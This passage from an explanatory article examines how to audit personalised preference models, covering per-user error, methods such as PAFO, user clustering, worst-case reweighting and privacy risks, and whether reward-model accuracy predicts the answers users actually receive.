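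As c rises from 0.6 for the most careless users to 1 for the most careful, support rises from 0.58 to 0.90 and accuracy from 56 to 80 per cent. The slope of accuracy on support is 0.75, which could be mistaken for a sign that the model serves users with rare preferences poorly, although nobody here has a rare preference. Repeating pairs would make the mistake visible, because the model's accuracy is only 4 points below the noise ceiling for the most careless users and 20 points below it for the most careful. An evaluator should therefore test whether support rate predicts how far accuracy falls below each user's ceiling, and check the result on new comparisons.

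### PAFO and the claim that no group loses

In June 2026, Zhao and colleagues used support rate to study personalised models and proposed PAFO, a training method meant to help minority users without harming anyone else. They tested it on two simulated populations:

- For PersonalLLM, they created 100 users with 20 training and 20 test pairs each. The 15 per cent of users with the lowest support rates formed the minority.
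- For DSP, a dataset of answers in five styles, they created 500 users who each prefer one style. Sixty per cent prefer the academic style and 25 per cent the business style, and these users form the majority. The other three styles have 5 per cent each. Support rate here is simply the share of users who prefer the same style.

PAFO starts from P-RLHF, the method in Dong and colleagues' test that learns a profile for each user, and also gives the model some of the user's earlier choices. After training the model on everyone, PAFO makes a copy for each minority group and trains it further on that group's data. It then trains a single model to fit the recorded choices and to reproduce, for each comparison, the probability given by the version for that user's group. The finished model doesn't need the user's group label.

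| Accuracy (%) | PersonalLLM minority | PersonalLLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard shared model | 56.67 | 87.88 | 31.47 | 78.76 |
| VPL | 50.33 | 86.71 | 30.91 | 77.18 |
| GPO | 34.00 | 88.82 | 33.73 | 78.22 |
| P-RLHF | 70.33 | 89.29 | 69.67 | 78.40 |
| Penalty on differences between users | 71.33 | 90.06 | 69.13 | 78.98 |
| Extra weight for the minority | 73.33 | 90.12 | 72.73 | 76.38 |
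| PAFO | 75.00 | 91.06 | 74.47 | 78.72 |

The shared model's 31.47 per cent on DSP is largely due to how the researchers built the dataset. Each pair compares the user's favourite style with one of the other four. A model that always ranked the academic style first and the business style second would be right for minority users 25 per cent of the time on average.

On PersonalLLM, PAFO is more accurate for both groups than all six alternatives. On DSP, it is more accurate for the minority than all six, but its majority accuracy is 0.04 points below the shared model's and 0.26 below that of the model with the penalty. Those gaps are 4 and 22 predictions out of 8,500, so the three models are effectively tied for the majority. Zhao and colleagues also say that PAFO is the only method that raises minority accuracy while preserving the majority's. It is the only one that does so on both datasets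 when the starting point is P-RLHF. Compared with the shared model, however, the penalty also does so on both datasets, without even PAFO's 4-prediction loss on DSP.

P-RLHF also accounts for most of the improvement over the shared model. On PersonalLLM, it raises minority accuracy by 13.7 points, and PAFO adds another 4.7. On DSP, P-RLHF raises it by 38.2 points, and PAFO adds 4.8.

The published averages cannot rule out a loss for some group, because the DSP majority combines two groups. The majority's gain of 0.32 points over P-RLHF could consist of a 1-point gain for users who prefer the academic style and a 1.3-point loss for those who prefer the business style. The three minority styles also share one average.

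The PersonalLLM result rests on little data. The 15 minority users have 20 test pairs each, and PAFO gets 14 more of those 300 pairs right than P-RLHF does. The 15 users are also not very different from one another. The experiment's settings put nearly all of each simulated user's weight on one of ten existing preference models, so the minority probably consists of near-copies of one or two of those models.

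The comparison with extra weight is also weaker than it looks, because Zhao and colleagues tried only weights of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 for minority comparisons. A group with 15 per cent of the data would need a weight of about 5.7 to count as much as the other 85 per cent. Larger weights might help the minority more or hurt the majority more, and we can't tell from this experiment which they would do.

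The copies trained further on minority data reached 86.67 per cent accuracy for minority users on PersonalLLM and 82.73 on DSP, but their majority accuracy fell to 74.47 and 49.41. PAFO gives minority users a smaller gain in order to protect the majority. Its advantage over P-RLHF held when the researchers defined the minority as the lowest 10 or 20 per cent of users. On DSP, however, the researchers knew each user's style in advance, so that test doesn't show whether an evaluator could have found the groups.

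### Clustering users by choices or mistakes

Clustering can reveal groups without a definition of the majority. Park and colleagues look for K preference models r₁ to r_K that maximise

$$\sum_u \max_{k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_u}\ln P_{r_k}(\text{choice } i \text{ of user } u)$$

A practical algorithm starts with several models, assigns each user to the one that best predicts their choices, refits each model to its assigned users, and repeats. When users have judged the same pairs, an evaluator can instead record which pairs the existing model got wrong for each user and cluster users for whom those pairs overlap.

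The maximum in the formula inflates measured accuracy because it selects for lucky results. Suppose two models are each right 65 per cent of the time for every user and make unrelated mistakes. If the evaluator assigns each user to whichever model did better on 15 comparisons, average accuracy on those comparisons will appear to be about 72 per cent. Assigning users based on some conversations and testing on others removes this bias. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adds another control by comparing its clusters of 30 users with random groups of equal size.

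Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, divided 21 annotators of Reddit summaries into two clusters but did not compare these with random groups. On held-out comparisons, a single model for all the annotators was 52.1 per cent accurate, and the models for the two clusters were 53.2 and 52.7 per cent accurate. They conclude that the clusters' models fit their members better, but they don't report the single model's accuracy within each cluster, so the increases could be due entirely to differences in the difficulty of the test pairs. They also give no uncertainty intervals. All three models were close to chance, while Dong and colleagues reached 68 per cent on data from the same source.

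The clusters may be due to chance. Shashidhar and colleagues represented each annotator by a learned list of numbers and grouped people with similar lists. For lists of eight numbers, they highlighted three pairs of annotators with a cosine similarity of 0.75 or more. Among 21 random lists of that length, about two of the 210 pairs would be that similar. They based the clusters on lists of 16 numbers, for which the highest similarity they mentioned was 0.45. Among 21 random lists of 16 numbers, about seven pairs would be more similar than that.

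Zhang and colleagues, who developed P-GenRM, clustered PRISM data by the model's written descriptions of what each user wants. Accuracy ranged from 58.1 to 75.1 per cent across clusters, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Chance alone gives a standard error of 4.7 points for the median cluster, which had 105 samples. The results therefore show no sign of a badly served cluster, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion.

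But their method could easily miss badly served people. If the model describes someone wrongly, the method groups that person with users who do fit the description. The model also writes a new description for each conversation turn, so one person's comparisons can end up in several clusters. Clustering by recorded choices would avoid both problems.

Summaries of behaviour are a poor substitute for those choices. The study of sexist tweets grouped annotators by how often they answered "yes", how often they agreed with the majority, and the entropy of their answers. Entropy adds almost nothing, because with two possible answers it can be calculated from the share of "yes" answers. Two people with identical figures could also disagree with the majority about completely different tweets.

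A model can predict users' choices well and still be unreliable for identifying which users are similar. Eldagla and colleagues' method predicted about 90 per cent of simulated users' choices, but in a related test it matched roughly half of users to the preferences assigned to someone else. An evaluator should rerun the clustering with different random starts and on different halves of the data, and keep only the groups whose members stay together across these runs.

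### Searching prompts and users for high-error subsets

Some failures are easier to describe by topic or situation. An evaluator can train a decision tree to predict the model's error from features such as the subject, the length of the prompt, or how often someone uses the system. Each branch that ends in a high predicted error defines a subset that the model may serve poorly.

Many of the subsets that a search flags as poorly served will be false positives. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 40 subsets defined by one feature and 760 defined by two. Even if the model served everyone equally, testing all 800 at the 5 per cent level would flag about 40. The evaluator should run the search on half of the users, write down the few worst subsets, and test only those on the other half. If a subset of prompts has a high error for everyone, the likely remedy is a better shared model, and the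 finding is weak evidence about minority preferences.

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) estimates the worst performance among all subpopulations of a given size that the chosen features can define. It also reports the size above which every such subpopulation meets a required standard. Model A from the earlier example has an error of 55 per cent for a fifth of users and 25 per cent for the rest. If the standard is an average error of at most 40 per cent, every group with at least 40 per cent of the users meets it, but some smaller groups don't. Model B meets the standard for groups of any size. These guarantees cover only groups that the chosen features can define, so a preference unrelated to all of those features can go undetected.

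### Worst-case reweighting over unknown groups

An evaluator can also search over weights on users. For groups that contain at least a share α of the m users, the worst case is

$$\max_{w}\sum_u w_u E_u \quad\text{with}\quad 0 \le w_u \le \frac{1}{\alpha m},\;\; \sum_u w_u = 1$$

The solution puts all the weight on the users with the highest errors, so the weighted error equals the mean error of the worst-served share α. In training, a developer can repeatedly recalculate the weights and adjust the model to lower the weighted error. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) shows that a related method limits the error of unidentified minority groups. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reviews a preference-learning method that instead starts from separate datasets and seeks the worst weighting of them.

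The 2018 paper warns that users with noisy data can be mistaken for a minority with distinct preferences. Suppose 10 of 100 users answer at random and have 50 per cent error, while another 10 have stable but unusual preferences and 45 per cent error. With α = 0.1, the random answerers get all the weight, though no training can lower their error. The evaluator should check whether extra weight reduces the selected users' error on new comparisons. If it doesn't, those users may be answering inconsistently, or the model may be unable to represent their preferences.

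Worst-case training has a mixed record elsewhere. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) tested several methods on health data and found that none consistently improved on ordinary training, though its estimates for small groups were imprecise. Developers should still report results by group because a method can raise average accuracy while widening the gap between the best- and worst-served clusters, as one approach did in the film recommendation tests in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026).

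### From 40 flagged users to a confirmed group

Suppose a model is right 70 per cent of the time for 480 users and 40 per cent of the time for another 20. The evaluator doesn't know this, and has 20 test comparisons from each user. Because all users have the same amount of data, raw and shrunken errors rank them in the same order. The evaluator flags the users for whom the model got 10 or fewer comparisons right and collects 50 new comparisons from each.

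| Expected number of users | Ordinary | Badly served |
|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 480 | 20 |
| Flagged, with 10 or fewer correct out of 20 | 23 | 17 |
| Confirmed, with 27 or fewer correct out of 50 new comparisons | 0.3 | 17 |

More than half of the flagged users had low scores only by chance. For each of the 40 users, the evaluator calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least as bad if the model's true accuracy were 70 per cent. A user with 27 correct out of 50 has a p-value of 0.012. If 17 users have 27 or fewer correct, the Benjamini–Hochberg limit for the seventeenth is 0.05 × 17/40 = 0.021, so all 17 are identified as poorly served. If the next user has 29 correct, the p-value is 0.048 and the limit is 0.0225, so neither that user nor anyone with a higher score is identified.

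Without the new comparisons, applying the same correction to the original 20 comparisons from all 500 people would have confirmed only about five of the 20 badly served users.

The evaluator has now confirmed that 17 individuals are poorly served, but not that they form a group. The evaluator notices that they choose plain paragraphs over bullet points about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for other users. Almost any set of 17 people would stand out in some way, so this pattern needs its own test. The evaluator writes down a rule that anyone who chooses paragraphs in at least 15 of 20 pairs offering both formats belongs to the group, then applies it to 1,000 new users.

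If the hypothesis is right, about 38 people will qualify, six of them by chance. The evaluator collects 30 other comparisons from each of them and from 200 of the remaining users, using pairs drawn at random from ordinary use. The preference model's expected accuracy is about 45 per cent in the group and 70 per cent outside it, a gap of 25 points with an interval of roughly 20 to 30. Repeating some pairs should then show whether the group's choices are stable. If they are, the evaluator has found a group of about 4 per cent of users that a developer can recognise and serve better. This group includes about three users whom the original search missed.

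### Reliance on simulated users

Most evidence that these methods work comes from users whose groups the researchers created. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) models each person's preferences as a mixture of a few prototypes. With two prototypes, its larger model reached 92.8 per cent accuracy on Reddit summaries. But the paper used a version of the data in which one group always prefers longer summaries and a minority prefers shorter ones. Recovering that rule is a useful check of the method, but we learn little from it about what real readers disagree on.

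Simulated users are also easier to sort into groups than real people. Eldagla and colleagues rejected simulated users who were too similar to one another and removed pairs on which a user was nearly indifferent. Groups of real people may overlap, and people often have to choose between answers they like equally.

Results can also change with the simulation. GPO had the highest accuracy for the minority user in Dong and colleagues' study (81 per cent) but the lowest for the PersonalLLM minority in Zhao and colleagues' study (34 per cent). Both studies simulated users with preference models, but Zhao and colleagues had only 20 training comparisons per user. Before relying on a discovery method, an evaluator should test it on simulated users that match the real system's likely users in amount of data, inconsistency and minority size.

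### The privacy cost of profiling

Finding people by their preferences means profiling them, which can reveal more than they chose to disclose. A cluster of users who prefer answers that affirm their faith is in effect a list of religious people. Written profiles are especially revealing because anyone with access can read them. Dong and colleagues call for strong privacy safeguards in real systems, and they used no identifiable information in their own study.

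More personal data doesn't always improve accuracy much. In a preliminary test by Zhang and colleagues, an AI judge with no information about the user was right 62.4 per cent of the time. Adding details such as age, religion and ethnicity raised this to 63.3 per cent, while adding the user's own statement of how the AI should answer raised it to 64.2 per cent. The differences are small, but they suggest asking people how they want the system to behave before inferring or collecting sensitive traits.

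An evaluator can reduce the risk by using pseudonyms, deleting profiles after the audit, and not publishing results for very small groups. A follow-up invitation could also reveal that the system has marked someone as unusual. It reveals much less if the evaluator invites a random sample of other users too.

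## Checking whether the error predicts the answers users receive

A lower per-user error on recorded choices does not guarantee that the person receives better answers.

In the simplest case, the error determines exactly how often users receive the answer they prefer. Suppose a system writes two answers and delivers the one the preference model scores higher. If the model predicts a user's choices between such pairs with 75 per cent accuracy, the user gets their preferred answer 75 per cent of the time. Picking at random would give users their preferred answer half the time, so it would serve the occasional users in the earlier example better than model A, which was 45 per cent accurate for them.

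With more candidates, the link depends on assumptions. Suppose that, across the answers a system might write, the model's scores and the user's utilities follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The user's accuracy a on random pairs then determines ρ, and ρ determines the average gain from picking the highest-scoring of N answers:

$$\rho = \sin\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac{1}{2})\big), \qquad \text{gain} = \rho\, m_N$$

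Here m_N is the average value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution (1.77 for N = 16). The gain is in standard deviations of the user's utility.

| Accuracy for the user | Correlation ρ | Gain from best-of-16 | How often the user prefers the selected answer to a random one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.71 | 1.25 | 83% |
| 65% | 0.45 | 0.80 | 72% |
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.28 | 58% |
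| 45% | −0.16 | −0.28 | 42% |

By this calculation, per-user error predicts the outcome closely, but only if the model stays accurate on the answers the system writes now and is as reliable about its highest-scoring answers as about the rest.

### Recorded pairs and current answers

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed how misleading recorded pairs can be. They trained preference models on different mixtures of recorded pairs and pairs that the language model itself had written, with an existing preference model standing in for human judgment. Three of the mixtures gave these accuracies:

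| Share of prompts with the language model's own pairs | Accuracy on recorded pairs | Accuracy on the language model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| Half | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| None | 76.2% | 58.7% |

An evaluator with only recorded pairs would rank these three models in the reverse of the correct order. Razin and colleagues found that models with high accuracy on recorded pairs but low accuracy on current answers gave poor results when used for reinforcement learning.

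A perfectly accurate model is always the best choice for best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning needs differences in score to learn from. Let V be the variance of the scores among the answers that the language model is likely to write, averaged over prompts. Razin and colleagues prove that the time T needed to raise the average score by a fixed amount is at least

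$$T \ge C\,V^{-1/3}$$

where C doesn't depend on V. If V is eight times smaller, this minimum time doubles. In their experiments, a perfectly accurate model with compressed scores improved the language model more slowly than less accurate models did. An evaluator of a personalised model can calculate V for each user, after putting everyone's scores on the same scale.

Some errors in a preference model's scores do no damage. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified language model that wrong scores hardly matter for answers the model almost never writes. Scoring a likely but mediocre answer too low can speed up learning, because the model might otherwise get stuck on that answer. They also designed accuracy measures that weight each error by the harm it does. These usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, but the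 correlation was sometimes still weak.

### Policy accuracy

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied reward-guided decoding, which personalises answers without training a separate language model for each user. The language model generates several likely next tokens (words or pieces of words). The system adds each token's log probability to a weighted score from the user's preference model and keeps the token with the highest total.

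Policy accuracy applies the same total to complete recorded answers. For user u, the total is

$$s_u(x,y) = \sum_t \Big[\ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r_u(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

where π is the language model's probability for token t, r_u is the preference model's score for it, and λ sets the strength of the guidance. Policy accuracy is the user's pairwise accuracy with this total in place of the preference model's score.

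The total score, which adds the language model's log probability to the preference model's score, can rank two answers wrongly even when the preference model ranks them correctly. Every token adds a negative log probability, so long answers tend to have lower totals. Suppose the language model contributes −80 to a long answer that the user chose and −50 to a short one that the user rejected. If the preference model scores the long answer 20 higher, its total is still 10 lower than the short answer's.

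On Reddit summaries, LoRe had an accuracy of 82.6 per cent and a policy accuracy of about 81 per cent. A method that fits a small network to each user had an accuracy of 76.8 per cent but a policy accuracy of 50 to 55 per cent. Across methods, the rank correlation between the two measures (Kendall's τ) was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the language model. At those values, the more accurate of two methods also had the higher policy accuracy about 54 to 66 per cent of the time.

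These estimates are imprecise because Rezk and colleagues had both figures for only eight methods. With eight items, two unrelated rankings typically have a τ about 0.29 above or below zero by chance. On PRISM, where τ was 0.17 to 0.29, the test used only one comparison from each of 139 users. The shared model's accuracy was 77.9 per cent on those comparisons but 64.5 per cent on the full test set. If we use the full-test accuracies and average each method's training runs before ranking, τ is 0.21 for the smallest language model and 0.50 for the largest. The study shows that accuracy is an unreliable guide to policy accuracy, but not that the two are unrelated.

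### A test against users' own writing

Policy accuracy still uses answers that the model did not write. To test newly generated text, Rezk and colleagues gave language models the abstracts of research papers and compared the models' titles with the authors' own. Their main measure was ROUGE-1, which counts shared words and is scaled here from 0 to 100. The table gives results for the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters.

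| Method | Preference-model accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | – | – | 45.5 |
| Shared preference model | 85.0% | 69.1% | 46.0 |
| Shared model that averages over tokens | 84.7% | 78.4% | 38.9 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 71.0% | 46.0 |
| Similar examples from the user in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 |

The shared model and LoRe differed by 19 points in accuracy, but this made no difference to the titles. Across methods, τ between accuracy and ROUGE-1 was slightly negative for every size of language model. Showing the language model the user's earlier examples worked best with the two larger models but did not help the smallest.

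There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the shared model, LoRe and one other method had nearly identical ROUGE-1 scores with every language model, which suggests that their guidance seldom changed the chosen token. If so, the methods' accuracy could hardly have affected the scores. Second, the rejected title in each comparison belonged to a different paper on a similar subject, so a model could often identify the right title from the abstract without knowing anything about the author's taste.

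The study also shows why a preference model should not be used to evaluate the outputs it guided. The shared model scored the titles it had guided above unguided ones 99.9 per cent of the time, although the guided titles' overlap with the authors' titles was only half a point higher.

### Does Personalized RewardBench contradict this?

Ma and colleagues call accuracy on their benchmark "a faithful predictor" of how a preference model will steer a language model. They used each of six shared preference models to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model, and also to train that language model by reinforcement learning. An AI judge then scored the answers against each person's list of requirements.

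The correlations they report are weaker than that description suggests. Spearman's rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. Two unrelated rankings of six models typically have a correlation about 0.45 above or below zero by chance. The least accurate model, at about 54 per cent, came second in both tests. Ma and colleagues found even lower correlations for PersonalRewardBench, but they tested the answers on questions from their own benchmark, which favoured their benchmark.

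Computing Kendall's τ from their rankings gives 0.20 and 0.33, about the same as in the study by Rezk and colleagues, but the two papers draw opposite conclusions.

In a much larger comparison, *RewardBench 2* (2025) used 113 preference models to pick the best of 16 answers, mostly on tasks with correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. The preference models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. The study also used 17 of them to train language models. Accuracy helped identify the weakest preference models for training, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good language models. Results dropped sharply when the preference model and the language model had different starting points.

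| | Rezk and colleagues | Ma and colleagues | *RewardBench 2* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference models | 8, mostly personalised | 6 shared | 113 shared, 17 of them for training |
| How the system used them | Token-by-token guidance | Best-of-16 and reinforcement learning | Best-of-16 and reinforcement learning |
| Measure of the outcome | Recorded pairs and users' own titles | AI judge with each person's requirements | Mostly tasks with correct answers |
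| Link with accuracy | Weak, or none for titles | Weak | Strong for best-of-16, rough for reinforcement learning |

Accuracy is thus most informative for best-of-N sampling and for models that differ widely in accuracy. Among models of similar accuracy, other properties can determine later performance. In *R-Align* (2026), for example, accuracies on one benchmark all lay between about 73 and 76 per cent, and their correlation with later performance was only 0.37.

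All these correlations compare models, but a per-user audit has to compare users of the same model. A more accurate model could give better answers on average whether its high-error users gained nothing or gained as much as everyone else.

### Accurate models that are hard to optimise

Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, compared users, but the users were scripted and the system was a simulated robot. Each user wanted the robot to run at a particular speed, and in some tests also with a particular height or energy use. Satisfaction was 1 when the robot's behaviour matched what the user wanted exactly, and fell towards 0 as the two diverged. They trained a preference model for each user until it predicted at least 90 per cent of choices, then trained a separate controller for each user from the same starting point.

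Many users who wanted high speeds were still badly served. For a target speed of 5, satisfaction stayed at 0.001 even after 3.2 million training steps instead of the usual 1.2 million. Kim and Choi then used the same preference models in a different order, starting with users whose wishes were easy to satisfy and using the resulting controllers as starting points for users whose wishes were harder to satisfy. Satisfaction at speed 5 rose to 0.445, but reached only 0.128 when they shuffled the intermediate steps. Among 100 users who differed only in preferred speed, the lowest satisfaction rose from 0.001 to 0.235.

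Since the preference models were the same, the earlier failure must have come largely from the training. A robot that starts with random movements has far more to learn than a chatbot that can already write in many styles, so the effect may be smaller in language models. Kim and Choi leave testing this to future work.

Best-of-N sampling has a similar limit. If each answer has a probability p of suiting a user, the chance that at least one of N independent answers does is

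$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each answer independently has probability p of having the values a user looks for, the chance that at least one of 16 answers has them is 97 per cent when p is 0.2 but only 15 per cent when p is 0.01. The survey behind Community Alignment found that language models often write no answer with the values some users look for. Even a perfect preference model cannot help those users, because it can only choose among the answers it receives.

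### What fitting individual users can cost

A personalised model can suit a user's tastes better but judge other qualities of an answer worse. Dong and colleagues measured the loss of up to 20 per cent on RewardBench, an earlier set of pairs in which one answer is better by general standards. They took a preference model that already did well on safety and reasoning, trained it further on individual users' choices, and tested it again. Its results fell substantially after training on PersonalLLM or P-SOUPS, but hardly changed after training on Reddit summaries, where users mostly agree.

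These figures describe the preference model's own judgments. Dong and colleagues did not test whether a chatbot using it gave more dangerous or less accurate answers. The cause of the fall in results is also uncertain. The simulated P-SOUPS users differ over expertise, informativeness and style, so they were probably not asking for unsafe answers. The model may instead have lost some of what it learned in earlier training. A developer could check this by training the same model on an equal number of pooled comparisons. If its results fell just as far, personalisation would not be the cause.

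### A per-user outcome check

The most direct test is to ask users which answers they prefer. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had three annotators compare personalised and generic answers in random order. The annotators rated 54.6 per cent of the personalised answers equal to or worse than the generic ones. AI judges rated personalised answers higher than people did, and several rewarded phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning", which had almost no effect on people's ratings.

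The annotators were judging answers meant for someone else, and their ratings agreed only modestly with one another. An outcome check should therefore use the same people whose error the evaluator measured:

1. Estimate each user's error from one set of comparisons, and invite random samples of users with low, middle and high errors.
2. Ask these users for new prompts, and add some prompts that everyone receives.
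3. For each prompt, have the current system write 16 answers and let the preference model select one. Generate another answer without any selection as the baseline. For a system trained by reinforcement learning, use answers from before and after training.
4. Show the user the two answers unlabelled and in random order, and allow ties. Mark answers that mention personal details, because they can reveal which one is personalised.
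5. Repeat some pairs later in the opposite order. Inconsistent users will show both a high error and a small gain, however well the model selects.
6. Have users judge some random pairs of unselected answers, which gives the model's accuracy on current answers.
7. Test the selected answers on safety and reasoning tasks too, and score them separately from users' preferences.

The gain for user u, with n_u judgments, is

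$$g_u = \frac{\text{wins for the selected answer} + \frac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{n_u} - \frac{1}{2}$$

Suppose an evaluator tests 100 users with low error and 100 with high error, and each user makes 20 judgments. The preference model's accuracy on recorded pairs is 70 per cent for the low-error group and 55 per cent for the high-error group.

| | Low-error users | High-error users |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on recorded pairs | 70% | 55% |
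| Win rate this predicts for best-of-16 | 78% | 58% |
| Win rate in the blind test | 66% | 55% |
| Accuracy on current answers | 60% | 53% |
| Win rate this predicts for best-of-16 | 65% | 55% |

The average gain is 16 points for low-error users and 5 for high-error users. If users' true gains have a standard deviation of 8 points within each group, the 95 per cent interval for the 11-point difference is about 7 to 15. In this example, high-error users benefit less from the preference model.

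Accuracy on the recorded pairs predicted a gap of 20 points, nearly twice the real one. Accuracy on current answers predicts both win rates to within a point, so the real gap is smaller because the model ranks current answers less accurately than the recorded pairs. The developer should collect new comparisons on current answers. If accuracy on current answers had been high and the gain still small, the evaluator would next check whether the 16 answers were too alike, or whether any of them suited the user.

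As with per-user error, 20 judgments from each person are enough to compare groups but not to tell which individuals benefit. The evaluator should repeat this check whenever the developer changes the language model, because Razin and colleagues found that the best preference model for one language model was not always the best for another.
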